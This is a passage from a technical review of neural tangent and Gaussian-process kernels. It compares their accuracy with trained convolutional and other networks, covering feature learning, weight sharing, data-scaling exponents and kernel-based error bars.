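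With between d_effˡ and d_effˡ⁺¹ examples, kernel regression learns the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree up to l, and essentially nothing else. The effective dimension d_eff can be understood as the inverse of the fraction of total input variance carried by a single signal direction. That fraction is r²/(r²d₀ + d − d₀), so its inverse is approximately d₀ + d/r². The kernel therefore learns quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, consistent with the eigenvalue formula of Karkada and colleagues.

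The table gives the number of examples for d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the dimensions Ghorbani and colleagues use in their simulations. The formula omits constant and logarithmic factors, so these numbers are only orders of magnitude.

| Variance r² of a signal coordinate | Effective dimension | Quadratic target | Cubic target | Quartic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
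| 8 | 128 | 16,000 | 2 million | 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 | 66,000 |

At r² = 64 the kernel does as well as it would if its inputs were restricted to the signal subspace. Raising the variance further does not help.

When r² is small, a network can outperform the kernel by placing all its weight vectors inside the signal subspace. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the width it needs for a given accuracy depends on d₀ and not on d or r². Their theorem assumes a smooth activation and shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it. In their experiments, which used ReLU, a trained network of width 4,096 had a much lower test error on a quartic polynomial target than regression with the limit NTK, and the gap widened as r² fell. The network's error also rose somewhat as r² fell, which the theorem does not predict.

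The gap is wider when the target is a single unit. Ghorbani and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a network with one hidden unit learns such a target from about d log d examples, while the kernel's error stays above a fixed positive value for any number of examples polynomial in d.

These results also explain why kernels do well on simple image datasets. Most of the variance in a natural image lies in its low frequencies (gradual changes of brightness), and so does most of the information about its class. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST by adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images, which spreads the variance over more directions without removing the useful ones. The network and the kernels had similar accuracy on the original images, but as noise was added, the kernels lost accuracy much faster. The researchers then replaced the low frequencies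 with random noise of the same mean and covariance, so that only the high frequencies, which have low variance, still carried information about the class. The kernel again did worse than the network, both on Fashion-MNIST and, in a convolutional version, on CIFAR-10. A fixed kernel can thus exploit low-dimensional structure in the inputs but cannot learn from the labels which directions matter.

### Output scale as the switch

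Whether a network's units move during training depends on the scale of its output. Chizat and colleagues show that multiplying the output of any differentiable model by a large factor makes training follow the linearised model, provided that the output starts at or near zero.

A model with two parameters shows how output scale affects the change in the tangent kernel during training. Let f = s(aw − 1), with a = w = 1 at the start, so f = 0, and train it towards the label 1. Gradient flow keeps a and w equal, and training ends when a² = 1 + 1/s. The tangent kernel is s²(a² + w²), so it grows by a fraction 1/s, which is 100 per cent for s = 1 and 1 per cent for s = 100. At larger scales, the parameters move less to fit the label. Lazy training therefore does not require a large network.

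Width matters because it changes the scale. With the factor 1/√m in front of the sum, m units whose contributions have the same sign can produce an output of order √m. The labels stay the same size, so the effective scale s grows as √m. With the factor 1/m the scale does not grow, which is why the mean-field limit lies outside the kernel regime. Larger initial weights also raise the scale. In a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases, doubling every initial weight multiplies the output by 2ᴸ⁺¹.

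Chizat and colleagues compared the factors 1/m and 1/√m in 100 dimensions, again with labels from a network of three units. As the network widened, the test error stayed near zero with 1/m but was high with 1/√m. They then trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at scales from 1 to 10 million. As the scale grew, accuracy fell and then levelled off, and eventually almost every ReLU unit was active on the same inputs after training as before. The table shows their results for networks with seven or eight times the usual number of channels.

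| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The gap of about 30 points overstates the value of feature learning. The linearised models had far more parameters than training examples, so they should have been able to fit the training set, but they reached only 55 to 61 per cent accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning: some eigenvalues of the kernel are so small that the corresponding patterns would take much longer to learn. They cite a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4 per cent and a method based on random features that reached 84.2 per cent, though ordinary training still did better than both.

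### Infinite width without a fixed kernel

In the mean-field limit, even an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a kernel that changes during training. The network's initial function has a typical size of 1/√m at width m, so it vanishes in the limit. Williams and colleagues note that finite networks fluctuate around the limit by an amount of the same order. In the limit, networks with different random initialisations therefore end up computing the same function, so the ensemble distribution from the section on Gaussian processes collapses to a single function.

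Yang and Hu extended this idea to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2021). The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* explains what they had to change. In the kernel regime, the gradient reaches the hidden units through output weights of size about 1/√m, so a training step changes each unit's activation by only about that much. Yang and Hu start the output weights at about 1/m and choose each layer's learning rate so that activations change by order 1. A weight between two hidden layers then changes by about 1/m, much less than its initial size of 1/√m, but the m weight changes feeding into each unit reinforce one another enough to shift its activation noticeably.

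According to the post, this limit outperformed both finite networks and the kernel limit in Yang and Hu's experiments. But it is much harder to compute, so the experiments covered only networks with very few layers or with linear activations. Its scaling also differs from the one practitioners use.

The post also argues that the kernel regime makes pretraining nearly useless. In the closed-form solution, pretraining changes only the initial function f₀, while the kernel stays the same. If a network has learned a function g and then trains on −g, the same objects with reversed labels, its final prediction at x is g(x) − 2q(x)g(X), where X is the set of training inputs and q(x) is the row of kernel regression weights. The error is 2[g(x) − q(x)g(X)], exactly twice that of a network that started from zero. A network that had learned useful features could keep them and reverse the sign of its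 output weights. Commenters objected that some combinations of many hidden units do change in the kernel regime. The post's author accepted this but replied that the kernel, which determines all later learning, stays fixed.

### Can extra width cost accuracy?

Widening a network makes it both more expressive and more like a kernel method, so experiments that vary width mix the two effects. *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (Pleiss and Cunningham, 2021) separates them using deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of each layer of random functions into the next. Each hidden unit is a draw from a Gaussian process, so even a model with one unit per layer can represent essentially any function. Bayesian neural networks are a limited-capacity special case of deep Gaussian processes.

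Pleiss and Cunningham prove that a deep Gaussian process becomes an ordinary Gaussian process as its layers widen. At finite width, the posterior mean is an average over many kernel predictors, each with a kernel that depends on the hidden layer's values. The data determine which of these values are probable, and so which kernels contribute. At infinite width the kernel is the same for all of them, so the average reduces to regression with one fixed kernel. In one example, they fitted a noisy step. With one hidden unit, the model learned a kernel with long-range correlations on either side of the step and short-range correlations near it. The infinitely wide model had the same correlation length everywhere and blurred the step.

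On six regression datasets with at most 1,000 examples, deep Gaussian processes usually predicted best with one or two units per layer, and Bayesian neural networks did best with 8 to 16. At larger widths, test performance fell towards that of the limiting Gaussian process. More depth helped on most of the datasets when the prior covariance stayed the same.

The evidence for ordinary networks is more mixed. Pleiss and Cunningham trained fully connected networks on MNIST with an L2 penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights. With a strong penalty, accuracy peaked at a width of about 1,000, and residual networks on CIFAR-10 peaked at 500 to 1,000 channels. With almost no penalty, wider MNIST networks did as well as narrower ones or better. Width therefore reduced accuracy when training approximated Bayesian inference under a fixed prior, but these results are weak evidence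 about unpenalised training or Yang and Hu's scaling.

### How the labels reshape the kernel

In the Gaussian-process limit, the width grows while the training set stays the same size. Ariosto (2024), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, points out that in practice the width of a layer and the number of training examples are often comparable. Two studies from 2026 look at limits in which the labels change the kernel.

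Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, let the width, the number of examples and the input dimension d grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is g(w*·x). They take one large gradient step on the hidden weights and then fit the output weights by regression on new examples. After the step, the hidden weights behave approximately like draws from a Gaussian with covariance (A·I + B w*w*ᵀ)/d, where A is close to 1 and B grows in proportion to the squared step size divided by d. The new last-layer kernel is therefore

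k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^½ x, Γ^½ x′), with Γ = A·I + B w*w*ᵀ

where k₀ is the kernel at initialisation. One step of training has the same effect as stretching the inputs along the target direction by a factor of √(A + B) before applying the old kernel.

For ReLU, a single step raises the eigenvalue of the linear function w*·x by B/(4d). The eigenvalue starts at about 1/(4d), so it grows tenfold when B = 9. Linear functions in perpendicular directions gain almost nothing. The leading eigenfunction, which at first depends only on the length of x, mixes with a quadratic function of w*·x. Far down the spectrum, the eigenvalues decay at the same rate as before, so the step mainly changes which functions the model learns first.

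This connects feature learning to the sample counts of Ghorbani and colleagues. The stretched inputs have variance of about 1 + B in one direction and 1 in the others, which favours a kernel. In 300 dimensions with B = 9, their formula gives an effective dimension of about 30 instead of 300, and the number of examples needed to learn a quadratic target falls from about 90,000 to 900. These estimates are rough, because the theorem concerns a limit and a smooth kernel.

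The step finds w* only if the slope of g has a nonzero average. For g(t) = t² − 1 the average of yx is zero, and a single step gives the kernel no preferred direction.

Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study Bayesian networks without any gradient descent. In the usual infinite-width limit the posterior keeps the NNGP kernel K, because a finite amount of data cannot outweigh the concentration of infinitely many random weights around K. Papagiannouli and colleagues therefore make the evidence stronger as the network widens, by multiplying the loss by the width and shrinking the output by its square root. Large deviation theory, which estimates the probability of very rare events, then gives the kernel that dominates the posterior. With unit noise, it is the matrix M that minimises

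½ yᵀ(M + I)⁻¹y + C(M)

where M contains the kernel values between training inputs. The first term measures how poorly M explains the labels. C(M) measures how improbable M is under random weights and is zero when M = K. With one training example, M is a single number. The first term falls as M rises, while C is flat at its minimum, so the best M is a little larger than K. In general, the best kernel differs from K whenever the labels are not all zero.

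The simulations support the theory on a very small problem. Papagiannouli and colleagues sampled the posterior of a ReLU network with 128 hidden units, given six points on a step function. At a test input far outside the data, the samples had mean 1.94 and standard deviation 0.19, compared with 1.88 and 1.98 under the usual scaling. The smaller spread mostly reflects the change of scaling, since 1.98/√128 is 0.17. The means differ by only 0.06, so the change in the kernel had little effect on this prediction.

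### What adapted kernels recover

Both studies leave room for a defence of kernel methods, because once the kernel has adapted, the rest of learning is ordinary kernel regression. In Lobo and colleagues' analysis, the second stage is ridge regression on the new features. Papagiannouli and colleagues predict with the usual posterior mean, using the adapted kernel in place of K. On this view, the weakness lies in choosing the kernel before seeing the labels, not in kernel regression itself.

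Lobo and colleagues tested the idea in 300 dimensions on the target g(t) = 2t² + 3t + 4 sin 2t, comparing regression with k₀, regression with k₁ and a trained ReLU network of width 400. As the number of examples grew, the network's test error approached that of k₁. However, they had built k₁ from the true direction w*, which the network had to find from the data. The result therefore shows how much a kernel can gain once the direction is known, but not how hard it is to find. A later section examines whether kernels from trained networks bring a similar gain on real data.

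With a fixed kernel, the Gaussian process's mean is linear in the labels and its variance depends only on the inputs. Neither holds when the labels help to choose the kernel, because different labels would have led to a different kernel. The variance formula takes the kernel as given, so it omits the uncertainty in that choice. Using the same examples to choose the kernel and to fit the regression adds a further risk, since a kernel that has adapted to label noise will make that noise look like signal. Lobo and colleagues avoid this by using separate examples for the two stages, which leaves fewer for each.

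## Does the kernel keep the advantages of convolutional and other structured architectures?

A fixed kernel cannot learn from the labels which features matter, but the network's architecture can build in some of that knowledge before training. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The infinite-width kernel always keeps the first assumption but keeps the second only if the network averages over positions before its output.

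### Locality and residual connections

In a convolutional network, the hidden units are grouped into channels. Each channel has one value at each pixel position, all computed with the same filter. The width m is now the number of channels. To keep the notation short, we consider a one-dimensional image with P positions and filters without biases that cover three neighbouring positions.

The kernel now has to track pairs of positions as well as pairs of images. Let Kˡᵣₛ(x, x′) be the covariance between a channel's value at position r in image x and its value at position s in image x′. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, derive its recursion:

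Kˡ⁺¹ᵣₛ(x, x′) = (σ_w²/3) Σₖ E[ReLU(u) ReLU(v)], for k = −1, 0, 1

Here u and v are Gaussian, with the variances and covariance that Kˡ assigns to position r + k in x and position s + k in x′. The expectation has the same ReLU formula as in a fully connected network. Locality comes from the sum, which covers only the neighbours of r and s.

Residual connections add a term to the recursion. The new layer's weights have mean zero and are independent of the layer's input, so the input and the layer's output are uncorrelated and their covariances add. In a fully connected network the recursions become

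Kˡ⁺¹ = Kˡ + σ_w² E[ReLU(u) ReLU(v)]

Θˡ⁺¹ = Θˡ (1 + σ_w² E[ReLU′(u) ReLU′(v)]) + σ_w² E[ReLU(u) ReLU(v)]

The added Kˡ carries the similarities of the earlier layer forward. With σ_w² = 2, each layer changes the cosine between two signals half as much as it would without the residual connection, so very deep kernels collapse more slowly. The practical effect can be small. Among the MNIST results that Novak and colleagues collect, one convolutional Gaussian process has a test error of 0.96 per cent with residual connections and 1.03 per cent without.

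### Where weight sharing disappears

A classifier has to turn the values at all positions into one output. It can flatten them into a long list and give every position its own output weights, or it can average each channel over all positions first, which is called global average pooling. Up to constants, the two kernels are

flattened: (1/P) Σᵣ Kᵣᵣ(x, x′)

pooled: (1/P²) Σᵣ Σₛ Kᵣₛ(x, x′)

In the recursion, Kᵣᵣ depends only on same-position terms in the layer below. The flattened kernel therefore doesn't depend on covariances between different positions, which are the only place where weight sharing matters. A locally connected network, which has a separate filter at every position, has Kᵣₛ = 0 for r ≠ s but the same Kᵣᵣ. Novak and colleagues conclude that without pooling, convolutional and locally connected networks have the same Gaussian process at infinite width.

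The tangent kernel behaves in the same way. Write xᵣ for the patch of image around position r. A flattened network with one hidden layer computes (1/√(Pm)) Σᵣ Σⱼ aᵣⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·xᵣ), and its filters contribute

(1/(Pm)) Σⱼ Σᵣ Σₛ aᵣⱼ aₛⱼ 1[wⱼ·xᵣ > 0 and wⱼ·x′ₛ > 0] (xᵣ·x′ₛ)

For r ≠ s, the output weights aᵣⱼ and aₛⱼ are independent with mean zero, so these terms average to zero over many channels. Only the same-position terms remain, which a locally connected network also has. With pooling, a single weight aⱼ serves all positions and aⱼ² has a positive mean, so every pair of positions contributes. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) gives the corresponding formulas for deep networks, which average over matching positions for the flattened kernel and over all pairs for the pooled one. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) likewise reduces the tangent kernels of networks with one convolutional or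 locally connected layer to fully connected tangent kernels on patches.

Suppose one image is dark except for a single bright pixel, and a second is the same image shifted by one position. With one hidden layer, the flattened NNGP kernel between them is 21 per cent of its value for two identical images, and the flattened tangent kernel is 11 per cent of its own. Both are zero for shifts of three positions or more. The pooled kernels have the same value for every shift. Pooling does not help with other transformations, such as rotations.

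Pooling also reduces the number of functions that the data must determine. *Eigenspace Restructuring* shows that the kernels with and without pooling have the same eigenvalues up to a constant factor. But pooling keeps only the eigenfunctions that treat all positions alike, so the number of eigenfunctions at each level falls by a factor equal to the number of positions.

*Synergy and Symmetry in Deep Learning* (Xiao and Pennington, 2022) describes the loss of weight sharing through transformations that leave a learning method's predictions unchanged. One such transformation applies a random rotation to the colour values at each pixel position, using the same rotations for every training and test image. The images then look like noise to a person, but an infinitely wide flattened convolutional network makes the same predictions as before, and so does a locally connected network of any width.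 A finite convolutional network's predictions change. A fully connected network's predictions stay the same even if a single rotation mixes all the pixels of the image together.

Training could restore the lost terms by making a channel's output weights similar at different positions, but in the kernel regime each weight moves too little to do this. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) tested this by shifting the CIFAR-10 test images. As the shift grew, a flattened convolutional network with 512 channels lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A flattened network with 128 channels, trained with weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly, and a pooled network was the most robust.

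### Exact kernels on CIFAR-10

The pooled kernel requires values for all pairs of pixel positions. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so each layer needs about a million values for every pair of images. Researchers had considered this infeasible for the full dataset until Arora and colleagues found an exact algorithm for ReLU networks that runs efficiently on GPUs. They compared the tangent kernels with finite networks of the same design, trained on all 50,000 training images without batch normalisation or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

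| Layers | Flattened network | Flattened NTK | Pooled network | Pooled NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernels are more accurate than the networks at three layers, and the flattened kernel is still ahead at six. Beyond that, the networks are more accurate. Depth raises the flattened network's accuracy by almost 16 points but barely changes its kernel's. Pooling raises the kernel's accuracy by 6 to 13 points, depending on depth.

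Arora and colleagues also fitted the kernels to only 2,000 images and suggested using such small tests, which need little computation, to choose between network designs. At 11 layers, the pooled kernel reached 51.9 per cent accuracy and the flattened one 43.4 per cent, correctly indicating that pooling works better. The test would not have identified the best flattened network, because between 6 and 21 layers the flattened kernel's accuracy fell from 43.4 to 42.5 per cent while the network's rose from 64 to 76 per cent.

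### When kernels beat networks

Lee and colleagues (2020) varied both the architecture and the training method. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. All used ReLU and were trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Basic training used a small learning rate, without weight decay or early stopping. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for networks in the NTK parametrisation.

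| | Fully connected | Flattened | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, basic training | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| Network with weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| NTK | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| NNGP kernel | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| NTK, whitened images | 59.7 | 69.8 | 83.2 |

The kernels beat the basic networks, except those with pooling. For fully connected networks, much of the kernel's advantage comes from averaging out the random initial function. An ensemble of 64 fully connected networks reached about 58 per cent accuracy, the same as the kernel. Ensembles of pooled networks reached about 85 per cent, well above the kernel on the same images.

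The flattened network gained the most from better training. Weight decay and early stopping raised its accuracy from 61 to 76 per cent, and a larger learning rate added about two points more. These settings take the network out of the kernel regime. Novak and colleagues also found that a larger learning rate helped a flattened network that fitted every training label. It reached 66.7 per cent with a small learning rate and 75.2 per cent with a large one, compared with 67.1 per cent for its Gaussian process. Fully connected and locally connected networks showed no such gain over their Gaussian processes, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the weight sharing that the infinite-width limit removes.

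Tuning also matters a great deal for kernels. Lee and colleagues tuned the noise term in the regression separately for each kernel, which has much the same effect as early stopping. They also whitened the images, a linear transformation that removes most of the correlations between pixels. This raised the pooled NTK's accuracy by six points, to within a point of the basic network on whitened images (83.8 per cent). After tuning, the NNGP kernel was usually at least as accurate as the NTK and needed about half the memory and computation. Its accuracy is surprising if one thinks of the NNGP kernel as a network that trains only its last layer.

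The pooled kernel also has very small eigenvalues, which 32-bit arithmetic starts to corrupt at around 10,000 training images. With 64-bit arithmetic, computing the kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU hours.

### Compositional kernels without tangents

*Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) drops the tangent part and builds kernels from three operations on pairs of positions: a sum over neighbouring positions for convolution, an average over 2 × 2 blocks for pooling, and the ReLU formula. These are the NNGP kernels of simple convolutional networks that pool in several stages. Replacing the ReLU formula with a normalised Gaussian function gave slightly higher accuracy, but Lee and colleagues point out that the resulting kernel does not correspond to any finite network.

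| Design | Kernel, CIFAR-10 | Network, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, images not whitened | 77.7% | 87.8% |
| 5 layers | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| 10 layers | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| 10 layers, Gaussian function in the kernel, mirrored images added | 89.8% | 93.4% |

The best earlier NTK with mirrored images had reached 81.4 per cent, so better pooling raised accuracy more than the tangent terms did. The 89.8 per cent figure is slightly inflated because Shankar and colleagues tuned one step of the method on the test images, which added about 0.3 points.

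Adding random crops and masked-out squares to the training images raised the network's accuracy to 96.0 per cent. Doing the same for the kernel was impractical because every altered copy counts as a new training example. With 100 copies of each image, the kernel matrix would have 10,000 times as many entries, and solving the regression could take a million times as long. Lee and colleagues avoid some of this computation by fitting separate kernels to differently altered copies of the training set and averaging their predictions. This raised the accuracy of their pooled NNGP kernel from 83.5 to 84.8 per cent, while the comparable network reached 86.7 per cent.

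### Standard networks against their linearised versions

The infinite-width kernels above belong to idealised networks. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network*, instead linearised two real classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, around their initial weights. LeNet dates from the 1990s and has about 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet dates from 2012 and has about 60 million. Samarin et al. trained AlexNet on 13,000 ImageNet photographs of ten kinds of snake.

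| Network and data | Ordinary training | Linearised |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide, MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% |
| LeNet, 60 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% |
| AlexNet, snakes | 53.8% | 35.2% |
| AlexNet, 4 times as wide, snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% |

At standard width, linearised LeNet classifies MNIST about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels. The outputs of LeNet and its linearised version diverged as soon as training began, but the gap closed as network width increased.

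Samarin and colleagues attribute the gaps to feature learning, but part of the cause is that the linearised models never fitted their training data. On CIFAR-10, the standard-width model reached only 42.9 per cent training accuracy. Fitting ten outputs for 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations, which a linear model with 60,000 parameters generally cannot do. The wider models have enough parameters but are probably poorly conditioned, as Chizat and colleagues found for larger linearised networks. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with a linearised pooled network. After more than 10 million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90 per cent. Its test accuracy was about 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the exact infinite-width kernel. Poor results from a linearised network therefore understate how well kernel regression can perform.

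### How the error falls with more data

A little tuning may change an accuracy gap at one dataset size, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly the error falls as the training set grows. In many tasks the test error is roughly proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and a larger β means faster improvement.

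They trained a five-layer convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. The network, its linear model at initialisation and its infinite-width kernel all used the same parametrisation, loss and optimiser, with learning rates small enough for the kernel models to converge. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
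|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

The gap remained after every change the researchers made to the training. The network's exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. A learning rate ten times lower gave 0.262 and one three times higher gave 0.333, so lowering the learning rate brought the network closer to the kernel but did not close the gap. The network also stayed ahead when trained with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum, or without early stopping.

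Since the network and its kernel must agree at infinite width, the network's error must eventually rise again as it widens. Vyas and colleagues observed the start of this rise. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The rise was larger in a second task, classifying house numbers as odd or even, with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. The equivalence theorems assume a width much larger than the number of training examples, whereas most networks in practice have far more examples than units per layer.

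Taking the kernel from a partly trained network did not restore the exponent. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097. The kernel from the network trained on more images was more accurate, but neither kernel improved as fast with more data as the network did.

The exponents come from two-class image tasks, so they may not hold for other data. Larger networks can also improve faster than these exponents imply. Xiao and Pennington measured an exponent of 0.43 for residual networks on ImageNet and found that in many of the best systems the exponent grows with the size of the dataset.

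### What explains the gap

Poor tuning explains a substantial part of the early results. Whitening closed most of the gap for one pooled architecture, and choosing a better kernel helped further. Poor tuning does not explain the remaining three-to-four-point difference between the best kernels of Shankar and colleagues and networks of the same design, or the difference in exponents under matched training.

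Missing structure explains why flattened kernels fail, since they cannot use weight sharing. It is a much weaker explanation for the failure of pooled kernels, which do use weight sharing. The infinite-width version of any architecture also lacks any structure that appears only after training.

The remaining explanation is feature learning. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, attributes the poor results of infinite Bayesian networks to its absence, and studies infinite networks with a few narrow layers (bottlenecks), which make the kernel flexible again. The width experiments of Vyas and colleagues support this view most directly, because the architecture, data and optimiser stay the same while the error moves towards the kernel's as width grows. They do not identify which features the network learns.

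*Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) tracks the trace of the empirical NTK, the sum of its eigenvalues, as networks and datasets grow. Both can reduce the error at similar rates, but larger networks change the trace at initialisation, while more data changes how it develops during training. A kernel fixed at initialisation can reflect only the effect of network size on the trace.

### U-Nets and transformers

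A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it again, and many diffusion models use one to remove noise. Urfin and colleagues use the kernel to study training time, which does not require it to match the network's accuracy. For wide networks trained on n images of dimension d, the kernel's eigenvalues for the overall structure of the data are larger than those for memorising individual images by a factor of order n/d. The time before memorisation therefore grows in proportion to n, while the time needed to learn the structure does not.

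They tested the account on photographs of faces. With a convolutional NTK, discarding the eigenvectors beyond a chosen rank controlled whether the model produced new images or copies of its training data. In finite U-Nets that had left the kernel regime, a penalty on the small-eigenvalue part suppressed memorisation. The spectrum was thus useful for predicting how to reduce memorisation, even in networks whose predictions the initial kernel would not reproduce.

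Limit kernels also exist for transformers, the networks behind language models, where attention lets each position use information from every other. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) extends the tangent kernel from fully connected and convolutional networks to essentially any architecture. The accuracy comparisons above do not include transformers, and a fixed kernel may suit them less well than it suits convolutional networks. Xiao and Pennington note that attention models for images have weaker built-in assumptions, lacking even translation symmetry, and match convolutional networks only with large amounts of data. If they make up for this by learning features, their initial kernels would miss most of what makes them accurate. The kernels that reproduced BERT's predictions in an earlier section came from the trained network, not from its initialization.

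### Where kernels remain competitive

On easy images, a convolutional kernel can match its network. Shankar and colleagues got 99.5 per cent on MNIST with both a five-layer kernel and the matching network, compared with 98.6 per cent for a fully connected NTK. On small random subsets of CIFAR-10, their kernels beat the NTK, and both beat a plain network of the same design. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations during training, made the network better than both. The kernels probably beat the plain network because it was hard to train on so little data. A kernel avoids this difficulty because it has no training run to tune, which also makes it attractive outside image classification. *Channel Estimation by Infinite Width Convolutional Networks* (2025), for example, uses a convolutional NTK to estimate how a transmission channel distorts a signal.

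The NTK also does well on small tabular datasets. An earlier benchmark on 90 such datasets, each with at most 5,000 examples, ranked it above random forests, Gaussian kernels and other classifiers. Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison between the NTK and the Gaussian kernel, but chose each kernel's settings by averaging over four validation splits instead of using one. Both kernels improved and the NTK's lead disappeared, with average accuracies of 83.2 per cent for the NTK and 83.4 per cent for the Gaussian kernel. Kernel regression is a good choice for such data, but there is no particular reason to derive the kernel from a neural network.

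## Does a kernel taken from the trained network give better predictions and error bars?

Kernels fixed at initialisation perform worse than trained networks mainly because they lack the features that training produces. One remedy is to compute the tangent kernel at the trained weights, as the linearised Laplace approximation does to get its error bars. But this kernel depends on the training labels, which limits what it can predict.

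### How the kernel changes during training

A single ReLU unit shows how the labels influence the kernel. Let f(x) = a ReLU(w·x). For two inputs on which the unit is active, the derivatives with respect to a and w give

Θ̂(x, x′) = (w·x)(w·x′) + a² x·x′

The first term adds similarity along w, while the second treats all input directions alike. If a = 1 and w has length 1, the kernel between a unit-length input and itself is 2 when the input points along w, and close to 1 when it is nearly perpendicular to w. Before training, w is random, so in a wide network the directional effects of many units average out. If training turns the units towards a direction v on which the labels depend, the added similarity moves to v. Regression with the new kernel then learns variation along v faster than variation in other directions.

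Chiefa and colleagues measured this process in the small tanh networks that physicists fit to proton data. The function f to be learned has one input, and each measurement is a weighted average of f over 50 grid points plus noise. In matrix form, y = Wf + noise, where W holds the weights and the noise has covariance C. Gradient flow on the squared error, weighted by C⁻¹, gives

df_t/dt = −Θ̂_t Wᵀ C⁻¹ (W f_t − y)

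The network's influence enters through the kernel Θ̂_t. The matrix WᵀC⁻¹W describes which aspects of f the data constrain and does not change during training.

At initialisation, only a few of the kernel's 50 eigenvalues were clearly above zero, whatever the width of the network. During roughly the first 20,000 steps, the third, fourth and fifth largest eigenvalues grew by a factor of 10 to 100. In a run that the researchers examined closely, the training error fell sharply when these eigenvalues jumped. The eigenvectors changed too. The leading ones moved towards the directions that the data constrain, and their shapes came to reflect the fitted function. A handful of them then sufficed to reconstruct the true function closely. (The paper's text puts the number at six or seven, while a figure caption puts it at four.)

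The kernel evolved in much the same way whether the networks trained on noise-free data, shared one noisy dataset, or each had their own noisy copy. In this problem, it therefore adapted to the underlying function rather than to the noise. Larger networks that can memorise their labels may behave differently.

After the kernel settled, gradient descent could no longer change the components of f whose kernel eigenvalues were zero. Part of the random initial function therefore remained in the trained network, which added to the spread between networks where the data didn't constrain them.

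### Why the trained kernel cannot replace training

A network with a linear output layer satisfies

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ∂f(x)/∂aⱼ

where the aⱼ are its output weights, with one more term if the output has a bias. The derivatives on the right are some of the features that make up the tangent kernel. Whatever function a network has learned, its own trained kernel can therefore represent that function exactly, using the trained output weights as coefficients. The squared norm of the function under this kernel is at most the sum of the squared output weights.

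Regression with a network's trained kernel thus agrees with the network partly by construction. If the network has memorised label noise, the function that contains this noise also has a modest norm under that kernel, so the regression may reproduce the noise. Data not used in training are needed to tell useful features from memorised ones.

The initial kernel can be used to forecast training, though often poorly. The trained kernel is available only after training, when the network's predictions are already known. It can still help explain those predictions, as in Engel and colleagues' experiments, or serve as a starting point for a related task. It does not show how a network of the same design would learn from a different dataset. Vyas and colleagues found, for instance, that kernels from partly trained networks improved more slowly with additional data than the networks did.

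Error bars are a more promising use for the kernel, because a trained network doesn't provide any. The kernel could supply them even if it didn't improve the predictions. They are hard to check on real data, where the true function is unknown, so physicists test their methods on simulated measurements.

### A test with a known answer

Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, reconstructed the same proton function as Chiefa and colleagues. This function describes the difference between the up and down quarks in a proton, counting antiquarks, at each value of x, the fraction of the proton's momentum that a quark carries. The researchers simulated the measured values from a known function but kept the settings and noise covariance of 248 real measurements, which cover x from about 0.07 to 0.75.

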